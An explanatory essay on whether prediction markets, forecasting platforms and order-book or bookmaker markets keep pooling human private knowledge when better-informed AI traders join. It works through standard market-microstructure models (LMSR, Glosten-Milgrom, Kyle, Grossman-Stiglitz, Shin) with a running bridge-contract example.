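# Do markets, forecasting platforms and deliberative bodies still pool human knowledge when much stronger AI joins?

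## How markets, forecasting sites and discussion pool what people know

Economists use the term "information aggregation" for turning what many people separately know into one estimate or decision. In prediction markets, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers treat the price as the event's probability. Stock and commodity markets aggregate information as a by-product, since anyone with information that the price does not yet reflect can profit by trading on it. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask people for probabilities directly and combine the answers. Juries, committees and citizens' assemblies pool what their members know through discussion.

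Aldridge (2026) points out in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that for most of the history of financial markets, people were the participants and wrote the rules with people in mind. In May 2026, however, the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading, according to Galanis (2026) in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. AI forecasters also now compete with human ones. It is unclear whether these institutions still collect what humans know once some participants are much faster, cheaper and better informed than any human. Correct prices wouldn't show that they do, because a price can be correct without reflecting anything a human contributed.

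### Scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the classic account of why pooling matters, as part of a case against central planning. He argued that no single mind has all the facts needed to work out the best use of a country's resources. If one did, the problem would be one of pure logic. The facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge", and much of that knowledge isn't scientific. A shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and somebody in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle. Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But he thought no statistics could convey the shipper's kind of knowledge to a central office, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in the details that matter.

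His answer was prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of users economise on it, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A price is easy to use because it conveys the conclusion without the reasons, but this also means that nobody can tell from a price who contributed what information.

### One question, pooled by average, price and talk

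Suppose people want to know whether a town's new bridge will open by 1 June. Based on public information, the chance is 50%. A clerk at the steel supplier, a foreman on the site and a secretary at the council each have one piece of private information, meaning a clue that is neither public nor known to the other two. Each clue is twice as likely to turn up if the bridge will open on time as if it won't. The clues are independent given the outcome, meaning that if you already knew whether the bridge would open on time, learning one clue wouldn't help you predict the others.

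By Bayes' rule, each clue doubles the odds. One clue raises them from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. Perfect pooling would use all three clues and reach 8:1, or 89%.

Each person on their own says 67%, so a forecasting site that simply averages their forecasts also gets 67%. Averaging helps cancel individual errors, but nobody made an error here, and averaging doesn't add up the evidence that different people hold. The site's operators can compensate by moving the average further from 50%, but they have to guess how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

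In a market, the clerk buys a contract that pays $1 until its price reaches 67 cents. The foreman infers from the rise that somebody has good news, adds his own clue and buys until the price is 80 cents. The secretary then buys until it is 89 cents. The final price combines their evidence only because the later traders interpreted the earlier price moves correctly.

Discussion can reach 89% fastest if each person tells the others the actual clue. If they report only their verdicts ("probably yes"), they may agree at 67% and stop there. Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that ideal reasoners who share a starting point and keep announcing their beliefs to one another must end up agreeing, but real conversations converge much less. Betting markets have the better record in the studies he collects. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard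 beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, which take bets on US presidential elections, came closer than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons.

### The order book and the scoring rule

Most large venues match traders through an order book, which is a list of standing offers. A maker adds an offer to the list, and a taker accepts one. Suppose the best offer to buy the bridge contract is 64 cents and the best offer to sell is 68. The 4-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, and people usually read the midpoint, 66 cents, as a 66% probability. Anyone who bought and immediately sold would lose the 4 cents, so the spread is a cost of trading. Liquidity is how much people can trade at once, at low cost, without moving the price far.

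Makers risk losing money to better-informed traders, who accept a maker's offers exactly when those offers are wrong. If the foreman learns something that makes the contract worth 80 cents, he buys at 68 and the maker loses 12 cents a share on average. Economists call this adverse selection. A maker can respond by quoting a wider spread, but then every taker helps pay for these losses, including people who know nothing about bridges.

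An order book also needs somebody on the other side. On an obscure question there may be nobody. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) for that situation. It is a formula that acts as a subsidised market maker, always ready to trade, with a known maximum loss. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, set out the formulas in one place. Take n possible outcomes of which exactly one will happen, and let qᵢ be the number of shares traders hold that pay $1 if outcome i happens. The cost function is

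C(q) = b · ln( e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b) )

where b is a constant the operator picks. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / ( e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b) )

and these prices always add up to 1, so people can read them as probabilities.

Taking logarithms of the price formula gives b · ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). A trader's profit if outcome i happens is the number of i-shares bought minus the money paid, which is the change in qᵢ − C(q). So a trader who moves the price of an outcome from p₀ to p₁ gains b · ln(p₁/p₀) if that outcome happens. The formula is designed so that a trader who believes the probability is 80% maximises expected profit by moving the price to exactly 80%.

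With b = 100, each of the three people in the bridge example buys 69.3 shares:

| Trader | Price before | Price after | Pays | Profit if the bridge opens on time | Expected profit, given what the trader then believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 50% | 67% | $40.55 | $28.77 | $5.66 |
| Foreman | 67% | 80% | $51.08 | $18.23 | $4.37 |
| Secretary | 80% | 89% | $58.78 | $10.54 | $2.83 |

The secretary's clue is as strong as the clerk's, but she expects to earn half as much because the price had already moved most of the way when she arrived. If she had held the same clue as the clerk, she would have earned nothing.

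In effect each trader pays off the one before, so the intermediate prices cancel and the operator's total loss is b · ln(closing price ÷ opening price) for the outcome that happened. Because the closing price can't exceed 1, the operator of a market that opens with all n outcomes equally likely can lose at most b · ln n, which is $69.31 here. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, restates the result as an average over outcomes, weighted by their closing prices. This average loss equals b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the closing probabilities have moved from the opening ones, so it doesn't depend on the number of trades. A larger b means that traders must buy more to move the price, but it also raises the worst-case loss, as *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (2017) explains.

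Polymarket, Kalshi and the large sports-betting venues all use order books instead of the LMSR, despite its tidiness. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) argue that this is because a market maker on an order book posts only offers it expects to profit from, while whoever funds an LMSR has to accept any loss the formula produces.

### Why anyone trades at all

The subsidy gives people a reason to trade that they might otherwise lack. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under fairly natural conditions, private information alone does not lead to trade. Suppose traders dislike risk, already hold positions that no further trade could improve for everyone, and agree on how to interpret evidence. Each then receives private information. If all of them are rational, and it is common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed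 trade acceptable, no trade takes place. The only remaining motive is to win a bet against someone else, and the other person's willingness to take the bet is evidence against making it.

In their worked example, two people consider a one-dollar bet on an event, with five possible background situations. The first person can tell only that the situation is 3 or 4, which gives the event a two-in-three chance of happening. The second can tell only that it is 2 or 3, which gives the event a two-in-three chance of not happening. On that information alone, both want the bet. But the second person can recognise situation 1, where the bet would be bad for them, and would refuse it there. So if the first person could tell only that the situation was 1 or 2, they should take the other's acceptance as a sign of situation 2, where they would lose on average, and refuse. By the same reasoning, the second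 person should refuse in situations 4 and 5. Both now accept only in situation 3, where the event has an even chance of happening, so the bet is worth nothing to either of them and slightly cautious people would decline it.

The theorem doesn't apply to real markets because somebody puts in money for reasons other than trading on information. In an LMSR, the sponsor provides this money. In other markets, it comes from uninformed traders, who trade for enjoyment, to hedge a risk or by mistake. Zang and colleagues argue that prediction markets depend on people who pay too much for one side of a question after informed traders have moved the price. The amount is limited, and everyone who trades on information competes for it. If an AI takes most of it, less is left to pay humans for what they know, even if the AI never trades against them.

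### When the price ends up containing everything

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) shows that, given some source of profit, whether the price absorbs all the private information depends on the type of security. The paper studies a small number of traders who each know part of the truth, start from the same prior beliefs and take account of their own effect on the price. If the security is what Ostrovsky calls separable, then in every equilibrium the price converges, as trading nears its end, to the value implied by the traders' pooled information. If it is not separable, then for some prior beliefs there is an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value.

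A market can fail to pool what its traders know. Suppose a contract pays $1 if two coins have landed the same way up, and one trader has seen the first coin while another has seen the second. Together they know the answer, but each alone still thinks the chance is 50%, so neither has any reason to move a price of 50 cents. If they could talk, they would settle the matter in seconds. A security is separable when this deadlock can't arise, meaning that there are no starting beliefs under which every trader, whatever signal they have seen, expects exactly the same value while the true value is still uncertain. Contracts that pay in exactly one state of the world are separable, and so are contracts whose value rises with the sum of the traders' signals, such as the bridge contract.

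The proof uses an imaginary outsider who watches every trade and whose beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while two values were still possible, separability would guarantee that some trader could expect to profit by moving the price, and a profit-maximising trader would not keep passing up that profit.

This strong result depends on demanding assumptions. Traders must be rational enough to infer what others know from their trades, and Galanis found that language-model traders pooled information about separable securities well only in his simpler set-ups. The result also assumes that traders get their information for free. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) showed that small changes in traders' private information can destroy separability, but that traders can pool their information on nearly all securities if they can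 buy more signals at a low enough cost. In that model, cheap AI research should help prices reflect what traders know, provided someone still has access to the relevant facts.

Actual market prices fall well short of pooling everything traders know. In *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) used a large set of laboratory markets in which the experimenters knew exactly what each trader knew. Prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. In *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, Bond (2025) applied a quite different method to real financial data and estimated that one representative investor's information is much more informative than the price. Human-only markets are therefore a modest baseline, and they are weak at pooling private information.

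### What a stronger AI brings

"Better" covers several distinct advantages, and they affect people differently.

Speed is the simplest advantage an AI could have. When news breaks, every standing offer on an order book is out of date, and the first trader to arrive can take it at the old price. Aldridge reviews the resulting race for speed in stock trading. An AI that was faster than the foreman but had no better judgement would take the $4.37 he would have made on any clue they both receive, and the price would reach the same level slightly sooner.

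A second advantage is better use of public information. An AI can read every planning document, supplier filing and local news report that bears on the bridge. This removes the edge of people who relied on patient reading, but not of those with private information. Sheng and colleagues (2026), whom Galanis cites, found that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than funds that did not. That fits this explanation, but we can't tell from a fund's returns which advantage produced them.

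An AI can exploit those private clues by inferring them from other people's trades. If the foreman buys in ten small lots to avoid moving the price, an AI that recognises the pattern after the first lot can buy ahead of the other nine, which is called order anticipation. His information still reaches the price, but much of the reward for it goes to the AI. Detecting informed traders is feasible. Galanis reports that Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) identified them from their trading behaviour alone in field markets that used the LMSR.

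AI participants could cheaply forecast thousands of minor questions that aren't worth a person's time. Thinly traded markets suffer from this lack of attention. An essay in Asterisk (2026) by the head of FutureSearch, a company that provides AI forecasters, describes the weekly COVID-19 markets that Kalshi opened in 2021, which drew about $8,000 of trading each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them put a 3% chance on German cases passing a threshold, which they did pass. But a thousand copies of one model reading the same pages would not form independent opinions, so averaging their forecasts would keep whatever error they share.

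### What the AI knows, and where it got it

How much a human's departure costs depends on how the human's knowledge relates to the AI's.

Sometimes the AI already has the person's information. If it has the steel supplier's delivery records, the clerk can leave the market without making the price less accurate.

Sometimes a person, like Hayek's shipper, knows something the AI does not. If a council secretary overheard this morning that a permit has been granted, the group can use that fact only if she trades on it, enters it on a forecasting site or mentions it in a meeting. The group loses it if she finds that taking part takes too much time or money, or if she sees the AI's forecast, assumes it must already include her information, and keeps quiet.

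Sometimes the AI's own estimate depends on human output, such as reporters' stories, analysts' research, people's forecasts or the market price itself. If people stop contributing, accuracy can stay the same for a while and then decline as that material ages. This delay makes the relationship the hardest of the three to detect from a track record.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can write down local know-how that once existed only in people's heads and help anyone process more of what has been written down. Both changes weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that the resulting centralisation could reduce incentives to invest in human capital, which would shrink the supply of knowledge worth writing down. Their argument is strongest for know-how that stays true for years and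 weaker for Hayek's example of the half-empty steamer, because a fact that one person noticed an hour ago has not yet been recorded.

### Four measures of survival

Whether pooling "survives" can mean four things, and they need separate measurement.

*Accuracy* is how close the price, forecast or decision comes to the truth. Forecasters often measure it with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better.

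*Human private information* is how much of the result comes from what individual participants knew but the public and the AI did not. Experimenters can measure it when they give participants the clues. Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly have to infer it, for instance by checking whether adding human forecasts to an AI's forecasts improves the result.

*Cost of taking part* includes the spread, fees, hours of research and losses to better-informed traders.

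*Human participation* is the number of people who contribute independently. Trading volume is a poor measure of it, because a few people betting thousands of dollars each can produce high volume. The analysis in Asterisk found that higher volume was associated with greater accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket only among markets lasting 90 days or longer.

The bridge example shows how a market can use more information overall and still lose someone's private clue. Suppose an AI enters the LMSR first. From delivery records and site photographs it works out the clerk's and the foreman's clues, and it finds two more of equal strength in public data that nobody had put together. The four clues give odds of 16:1, so the AI moves the price to 94%, and the clerk and the foreman have nothing to add. The secretary's private clue would bring the price to 97%, but her expected profit from trading on it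 has dropped from $2.83 to 88 cents. If the time it takes her to trade is worth $2.50, she no longer takes part, and the price stays at 94%.

The price is more accurate because it now reflects four clues instead of three. But the number of people trading has fallen from three to zero, so people no longer supply any private information. The secretary's time costs the same as before, but trading would earn her less than a third as much. If her clue had been equally strong bad news, the right price would be 89%. She would expect to earn $1.99 by moving the price there, which would still be too little for her to trade, and the market would stay at 94%.

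## How a better-informed trader drives up costs and can close a market

The secretary in the bridge example stayed away because the AI had left her too little to earn. On an order book, no sponsor covers the market makers' losses, so they protect themselves by quoting a wider spread. That spread can also drive out people whose clues are still worth something at the current price, even before the price reflects anything the AI knows.

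### Where the spread comes from

Glosten and Milgrom (1985) gave the standard account in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*. In their model, anonymous traders arrive one at a time. Each can buy one share at the market maker's selling price (the ask), sell one at its buying price (the bid), or leave. The maker has no costs and doesn't mind risk, and competition holds its expected profit on every trade to zero. It still quotes a spread between the two prices, because a trader's wish to buy is evidence that the share is worth more than the maker thought. The ask must therefore equal the share's expected value given that the next trader buys.

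Glosten and Milgrom say that the informed traders in this model may simply be "particularly skillful in processing public information" and don't need inside information. An AI that reads every planning document also fits that description.

Take the bridge contract at even odds, and suppose that a share m of arriving traders are AIs that know whether the bridge will open on time. The others buy or sell at random. If the bridge will open on time, the next trader buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. If it won't, only an uninformed trader would buy, so the probability is (1 − m)/2. By Bayes' rule, a purchase raises the chance of an on-time opening from one half to (1 + m)/2, and a sale lowers it to (1 − m)/2. So

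ask = (1 + m)/2, bid = (1 − m)/2, spread = m.

With m = 0.2, the ask is 60 cents and the bid is 40 cents. Of every 100 buyers, 20 are AIs that gain 40 cents each, and 80 are uninformed people who lose 10 cents each on average. The maker breaks even because the AIs' total gain and the uninformed buyers' total loss are both $8.

Now an engineer arrives whose private information implies a 58% chance. Without the AIs, both quotes would be 50 cents and she would buy. With them, she can only buy at 60 or sell at 40, so she leaves without trading and the price never reflects what she knew. At even odds, the market loses every clue that would shift a trader's estimate by less than m/2, where m is the AIs' share of arriving traders. Clues as strong as the clerk's, which justify a price of 67 cents, can still move the price until a third of arriving traders are AIs.

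AIs that know the outcome will push the price there without the engineer's clue, but her clue still has value if the AIs only have a better estimate. Suppose they all share one forecast that is right 90% of the time. The ask is then 0.5 + 0.4m, which again comes to 60 cents if a quarter of traders are AIs. If the engineer's clue is independent of that forecast given the outcome, combining the two would raise the estimated probability from 90% to 93%, which the market can't reach unless she trades.

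### How long the spread stays wide

Every trade gives the makers evidence, so the spread narrows over time. When the AIs know the outcome, each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + m)/(1 − m) and each sale divides them by the same factor. For a contract that will pay out, the price takes about 230 trades on average to reach 99 cents at m = 0.1, but only about 60 at m = 0.2. Glosten and Milgrom found the same pattern in their example. Doubling a small share of insiders roughly doubles the spread at any given price, but prices then take a quarter as long to reflect nearly everything the insiders know. Over a long enough period, the average spread is lower with more insiders.

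A one-time information advantage would therefore delay the engineer's contribution but not necessarily prevent it. Once the price has settled at the AIs' estimate of 90%, the spread has narrowed and she can buy, if she is still watching and a gain of less than 3 cents a share is worth her time. Her wait depends on how busy the market is. Sixty trades might take minutes in a presidential election market, but they take three days for a contract that trades 20 times a day, and by then the AIs may have learned something new.

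### When the uninformed leave

So far, uninformed traders have been assumed to trade at any price. Real ones stay away when a trade costs more than the fun of the bet or the protection of the hedge is worth to them. Suppose these values are spread evenly between 0 and 20 cents per trade. Each trader then stays away if the half-spread s, the average cost of one trade, exceeds their value. With s in dollars, a fraction 1 − 5s of them remains.

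Let I be the number of informed traders for each potential uninformed one. An informed trader pays 0.5 + s for something worth $1, or does the mirror image on the selling side, and gains 0.5 − s. The maker breaks even when what it collects from the uninformed equals what it loses to the informed:

s(1 − 5s) = I(0.5 − s), or 5s² − (1 + I)s + I/2 = 0.

Competition between makers selects the smaller solution.

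| Informed traders per 100 potential uninformed traders | Half-spread | Uninformed traders who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 cents | 86% |
| 10 | 6.4 cents | 68% |
| 12 | 8.9 cents | 56% |
| 12.7 | 11.2 cents | 44% |
| 15 | none breaks even | 0% |

Costs rise faster than the number of informed traders because each trader who drops out leaves fewer people to share the makers' losses. The engineer, whose clue is worth 8 cents a share, drops out when I passes about 0.11. When I exceeds about 0.127, the equation has no solution and the market closes.

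At I = 0.15, the market makers would need a half-spread of 6.5 cents to break even if everyone stayed. But about a third of the uninformed traders leave at 6.5 cents, so the makers need 9.1. That drives out more traders, and the break-even half-spread climbs through 10.8, 12.3, 14.0 and 16.7 cents to 23.7, which nobody will pay. Just below the threshold for this collapse, 44% of the uninformed traders were still trading, so anyone watching the number of participants would have had little warning.

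In this example, uninformed traders pay at most 5 cents a head in total, which happens when the half-spread is 10 cents. A single operator controlling all the informed trading would therefore maximize its profit by holding I at 0.125, just below the level that closes the market. Rival operators have less reason to hold back, because each gains from its own extra trades, while the wider spread those trades cause hurts all of them.

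When a market closes, it loses the AI's information too. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a closed market tends to stay closed, because informed traders can no longer reveal anything by trading. It reopens only when the informed traders leave or their information gets out another way. A market can also stay open but get stuck with a large spread. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, describes a model by Dow in which uninformed traders trade more when they expect a liquid market, which keeps the spread small, and less when they expect an illiquid one, which makes it large.

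Whether any of this happens depends on how readily uninformed traders leave. Glosten and Milgrom proved that if uninformed traders trade the same amount at any price, the market never closes, because the maker can raise the ask until it covers its losses. In their example with price-sensitive traders, a share is worth either $1 or $11. If 30% of traders are insiders and the higher value has, for example, a one-in-five chance, no ask price lets the maker break even, although it can still quote a bid. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) report in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* that makers on Kalshi stay in markets they should abandon under the standard theory, because other customers there overpay.

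Part of the problem is that market makers must break even on each trade. Glosten and Milgrom note that everyone could be better off if a maker took losses on some trades and recouped them on others, for instance if it had some monopoly power and a limit on its spread. Competition prevents this in their model because rivals would undercut the maker on its profitable trades.

### One patient trader

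A trader with a large advantage can use it gradually. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models how a single insider would trade, given the effect of its own orders on the price. Market makers see only the total of all orders, so uninformed trading helps hide the insider's.

In the simplest version there is one round of trading. The makers start from a price p₀ and raise it by λ for each share of net buying, so λ (lambda) measures price impact. An insider who knows that the value is v and buys x shares expects to earn (v − p₀ − λx)·x. The best order is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which on average takes the price halfway to v. The makers know that the insider behaves this way, and if values and uninformed orders follow normal distributions, they break even by setting

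λ = S/(2U).

Here S is the standard deviation of the value given what the makers know, and U is the standard deviation of the net number of shares that uninformed traders buy.

Suppose S is 10 cents and U is 1,000 shares. An order for 1,000 shares then moves the price by 5 cents. An AI that knows the contract is worth 10 cents more than its price buys 1,000 shares and expects to make $50.

If half the uninformed volume disappears, λ doubles and the same order moves the price by 10 cents. The AI trades and earns half as much, but the price is just as informative because the ratio of informed to uninformed orders hasn't changed. In Kyle's model, many uninformed traders could therefore leave without making the price less accurate. This holds only because the insider has its information from the start and doesn't pay for research.

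A human with a private clue is worse off, though. Suppose her clue is worth 4 cents a share. If the makers don't change λ on her account, her best order earns $8 at the original λ and $4 when λ doubles. If the time it takes her to trade is worth $5, she stops trading when λ doubles, and the price no longer reflects what she knew, though it reflects as much of the AI's information as before.

With many rounds, the insider trades a little in each, because each purchase raises the price of the next. Kyle showed that as the rounds merge into continuous trading, the insider's information enters the price at a constant rate and the price reaches v only at the close. The insider's expected profit is twice what it would be with a single round. Halfway through, half of the makers' original uncertainty (measured as variance) remains, so they are still protecting themselves against the insider at the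 other traders' expense.

Kyle's price impact, λ, and Glosten and Milgrom's spread are closely related. Vives reports Back and Baruch's result that when uninformed traders arrive often and trade in small amounts, the spread is about 2λ times the order size.

### Several AIs with the same information

Kyle's insider can be patient because nobody else has its information. If two companies' AIs read the same filings, a company that waits will find that the other has already moved the price. In *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) modelled several traders with the same information and found that their competition reveals most of it very rapidly. In the limit of continuous trading, the price reflects all of it immediately and market depth becomes infinite, meaning that orders no longer move the price.

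Some of this shows up even in a single round. If n insiders share the same information and each takes the others' orders as given, the price absorbs n/(n + 1) of it. With the same numbers as before:

| AIs with the same information | Share of it in the price after one round | Price move per 1,000 shares | Expected combined profit | Expected profit per AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 cents | $50 | $50 |
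| 4 | 80% | 4 cents | $40 | $10 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 cents | $30 | $3.33 |

A human who has information the AIs lack does better trading against nine AIs than against one, because the market is deeper and the price already reflects most of what the AIs know.

The result requires the AIs to know the same things. When informed traders have different signals, each can learn from the others' orders. Vives describes simulations by Foster and Viswanathan in which such traders trade cautiously, hoping their rivals will reveal their information first. The less correlated their signals, the less the price reveals. Back, Cao and Willard found that beyond some point in the trading period, the market would have been better informed with a single informed trader than with several competing ones.

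AIs built on similar models and fed similar data are probably closer to Holden and Subrahmanyam's case. But in the theory, the shared information is correct. If nine AIs made the same mistake, competition would push their error into the price just as quickly.

High costs therefore persist only if the AIs keep gaining fresh advantages. Even a lone insider behaves differently when new information keeps coming. Chau and Vayanos (2005), in *Strong-form efficiency with monopolistic insiders*, modelled an insider who continually observes the expected growth rate of an asset's dividends. When trading is nearly continuous, this insider reveals its information almost at once but still makes a profit. A price can therefore reflect almost everything an AI knows while the AI keeps profiting at other traders' expense.

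A faster trader has an advantage each time news arrives, so a lone fastest AI could impose costs indefinitely. A trader that reads public documents better has an advantage with each new document, but only until competitors catch up. An advantage from one exclusive data set disappears once the price reflects that data. Of the three, the reading advantage seems most likely to fade as similar models spread.

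### When the AI is the market maker

This assumes that market makers know less than the AI, but the AI could be the market maker. Glosten and Milgrom note that a market maker who knows everything the informed traders know, and more, would quote a single price with no spread.

An order book also lets such a maker share what it knows before anyone trades. Feil and Nendel (2026) explain in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* that makers on an order book can revise or cancel their quotes when news arrives, so the price can move without a trade, whereas under the LMSR it can't. An AI maker that withdrew its outdated offers within milliseconds would leave a fast taker little to profit from.

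A market maker doesn't need to know more than the traders at the start. In *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model*, Das built a program that estimates a stock's changing value and uses that estimate to set its quotes, and tested it in simulated markets where some traders had noisy information about the value and others had none.

This arrangement could suit people with private information very well, because the maker now has to guard only against customers who have information it lacks. If 2% of arriving traders have a clue as strong as the secretary's and the AI's own estimate is 50%, the break-even spread is about two thirds of a cent. The engineer can then buy at just over 50 cents, and the maker treats her purchase as evidence and raises its quotes.

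But break-even pricing requires several market makers with equally good information. If one AI is far ahead of the rest, a weaker maker that matches its quotes will mostly trade when its own estimate is wrong. The weaker maker therefore has to quote a wider spread, and the leading AI can quote a slightly narrower one and keep the difference. The cost of trading then depends on how far behind the second-best maker is, so customers could benefit little from the leader's knowledge.

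A dominant market maker, including an AI, may also have reason to quote a price that differs from its own estimate of the probability, even if that estimate is accurate. Bartlett and O'Hara recount Levitt's 2004 study of betting on American football, where bookmakers relied on specialists who forecast at least as well as any bettor. A bookmaker with such forecasts and market power can earn more by skewing its price to exploit customers' biases.

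### The bookmaker who closes

Bookmakers usually know less than their best-informed customers. In 1991 the economist Hyun Song Shin modelled a monopolist bookmaker that faces some bettors with inside information. The bookmaker shortens the odds to protect itself, and if there are enough insiders, it withdraws and the market closes. This can happen even though a monopolist can charge ordinary customers more than competing bookmakers could, which might help it tolerate many insiders.

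The effect of insiders on betting odds depends on how wrong the ordinary customers are. *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (Whelan, 2023) generalises Shin's model of a match between two teams. In the generalised model, insiders hold a share of the money available for betting and always back the winner. Everyone else makes their own estimate of each team's chances and bets only if the odds look at least fair.

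Shin had assumed that these estimates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, whatever the true probability. Many bettors would then be far wrong and accept very poor odds, so the bookmaker would still profit when insiders hold 10% of the money. But the probabilities implied by the bookmaker's odds would also add up to 130–150%. Whelan found average totals of about 107% in 84,230 professional football matches and 106% in 58,112 tennis matches.

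Whelan therefore assumed that the estimates were within six percentage points of the truth and that the bookmaker's costs were 2% of each bet. If insiders account for 2.5% of the money, the bookmaker can profit only from matches where the favourite's chance of winning exceeds 67%. At 5%, that chance must exceed 85%. At higher shares every match loses money, so the bookmaker's best choice is to take no bets. By Whelan's formulas, an evenly balanced match becomes unprofitable once insiders account for more than about 2.1% of the money.

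It is hard to tell how close real bookmakers are to that limit. Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, proposed inferring the amount of insider betting from bookmakers' prices. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (2025) argues that such estimates tend to be too high and often detect insiders where there are none.

Whelan's model implies that bookmakers would be more vulnerable to insiders if ordinary bettors started consulting good AI forecasts. The bettors' estimates would move closer to the truth and to each other, leaving the bookmaker with fewer mistakes to profit from. If the estimates lay within three points of the truth instead of six, the share of insider money that a bookmaker could survive on an even match would fall from about 2.1% to about 0.65%.

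## Whether people still have reason to find things out

The clerk, the foreman and the engineer in the earlier examples already had their clues, so they only had to decide whether trading on them would pay. But most information takes work to get, such as phoning suppliers, reading a contract or driving out to a building site. A trader will do this work only if the expected profit justifies it, so an AI that reduces the profit can stop people from finding things out.

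### Why prices have to stay slightly wrong

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) explain why there is no stable outcome in which prices reveal everything researchers find, as long as information costs money and is worth buying. If prices did reveal everything, any one researcher could stop paying for research, learn the same thing from the price and do just as well. Since this is true of all of them, they would all stop. But then the price would reveal nothing, and a trader could profit by paying for information, so that situation wouldn't last either.

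In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, noise solves the problem. The asset's supply varies at random, so someone who sees a high price can't tell whether researchers have good news or supply is short. The price then reveals only part of what researchers know. Traders take up research until it earns no more than it costs. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

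They worked out the exact condition for an example with normally distributed values and traders who dislike risk. A trader is indifferent between doing research and just watching the price when

c = (1/2a) · ln( V_price / V_research )

Here c is the cost of the research and a measures how much traders dislike risk. V_price is the variance of the asset's value for someone who sees only the price, and V_research is the variance for someone who has done the research. If c is lower than the right-hand side, more people do research, the price reveals more, and V_price falls until the two sides are equal.

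Suppose the variance starts at 100 and research can remove 80 of it. The remaining 20, V_research, is luck that nobody can foresee. If the cost of human research is such that V_price settles at 40, twice V_research, then the price reflects 60 of the 80 that research could remove, or 75%.

| Cost of research, relative to a human's | Variance left for someone who sees only the price | Share of the discoverable information in the price |
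|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 75% |
| 1/2 | 28 | 90% |
| 1/10 | 21 | 98% |

If research cost more than about 2.3 times the human figure, nobody would do it and the price would contain none of this information.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the condition. If half of the random trading disappears, half of the researchers quit, the rest earn as much as before, and the price stays just as informative. This result is more reassuring than the market closures of the previous section, but it holds only when many people can each buy the same information. Kyle's lone insider earns half as much when half of the uninformed volume leaves. If that no longer covers the cost of the research, the insider quits and the market loses all of the information, because nobody else can discover it.

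### An AI that learns the same thing for less

Now suppose AIs can get exactly the same information for a tenth of what it costs people. AIs take up research until trading on the information earns only a tenth of the human cost. The price then reflects 98% of the information instead of 75%, and every human researcher quits because trading no longer covers their costs. The market loses nothing, because the AIs have everything these people would have found, and the people can spend their time on something else.

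Cheaper information also helps traders pool what they already know, and Galanis and Mikhalishchev found that this improvement comes abruptly as the cost falls.

This good outcome depends on competition between AIs. If only one company had the cheap information, its AI would profit more by trading slowly, like Kyle's insider, and the price would stay further from the truth. The outcome also depends on the AIs not getting their information from the people who quit, such as newsletter writers who paid for their phone calls by trading on what they heard.

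Grossman and Stiglitz showed that trade dwindles as information becomes so cheap that nearly everyone has it, because people with the same beliefs have little reason to trade. If the market has fixed running costs, it might then close, and anyone with private information could no longer trade on it there.

### Information that only one person can get

An AI can't replace the engineer if she has to inspect the bridge's bearings herself, but it can make her inspection more or less valuable.

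Goldstein and Yang (2015), in *Information Diversity and Complementarities in Trading and Information Acquisition*, extended the Grossman–Stiglitz model to an asset whose value is the sum of two independent parts. For a company, these might be its technology and the demand for its products. A trader can pay to learn one part or the other. More people learning the same part always makes it less valuable to learn. When more people learn the other part, there are two opposing effects:

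- The price becomes more informative about the asset as a whole, so someone who does no research can do nearly as well as someone who does. This makes research less attractive.
- A trader who has researched one part faces less risk from the part they don't understand. They can take larger positions, so their research earns more.

The risk effect is stronger when traders are already betting more heavily on the other part than on this one. Suppose AIs research technology and people research demand. While technology research is the more expensive of the two, making it cheaper leads some people to stop researching demand. Once it is the cheaper one, further cost reductions lead more people to start.

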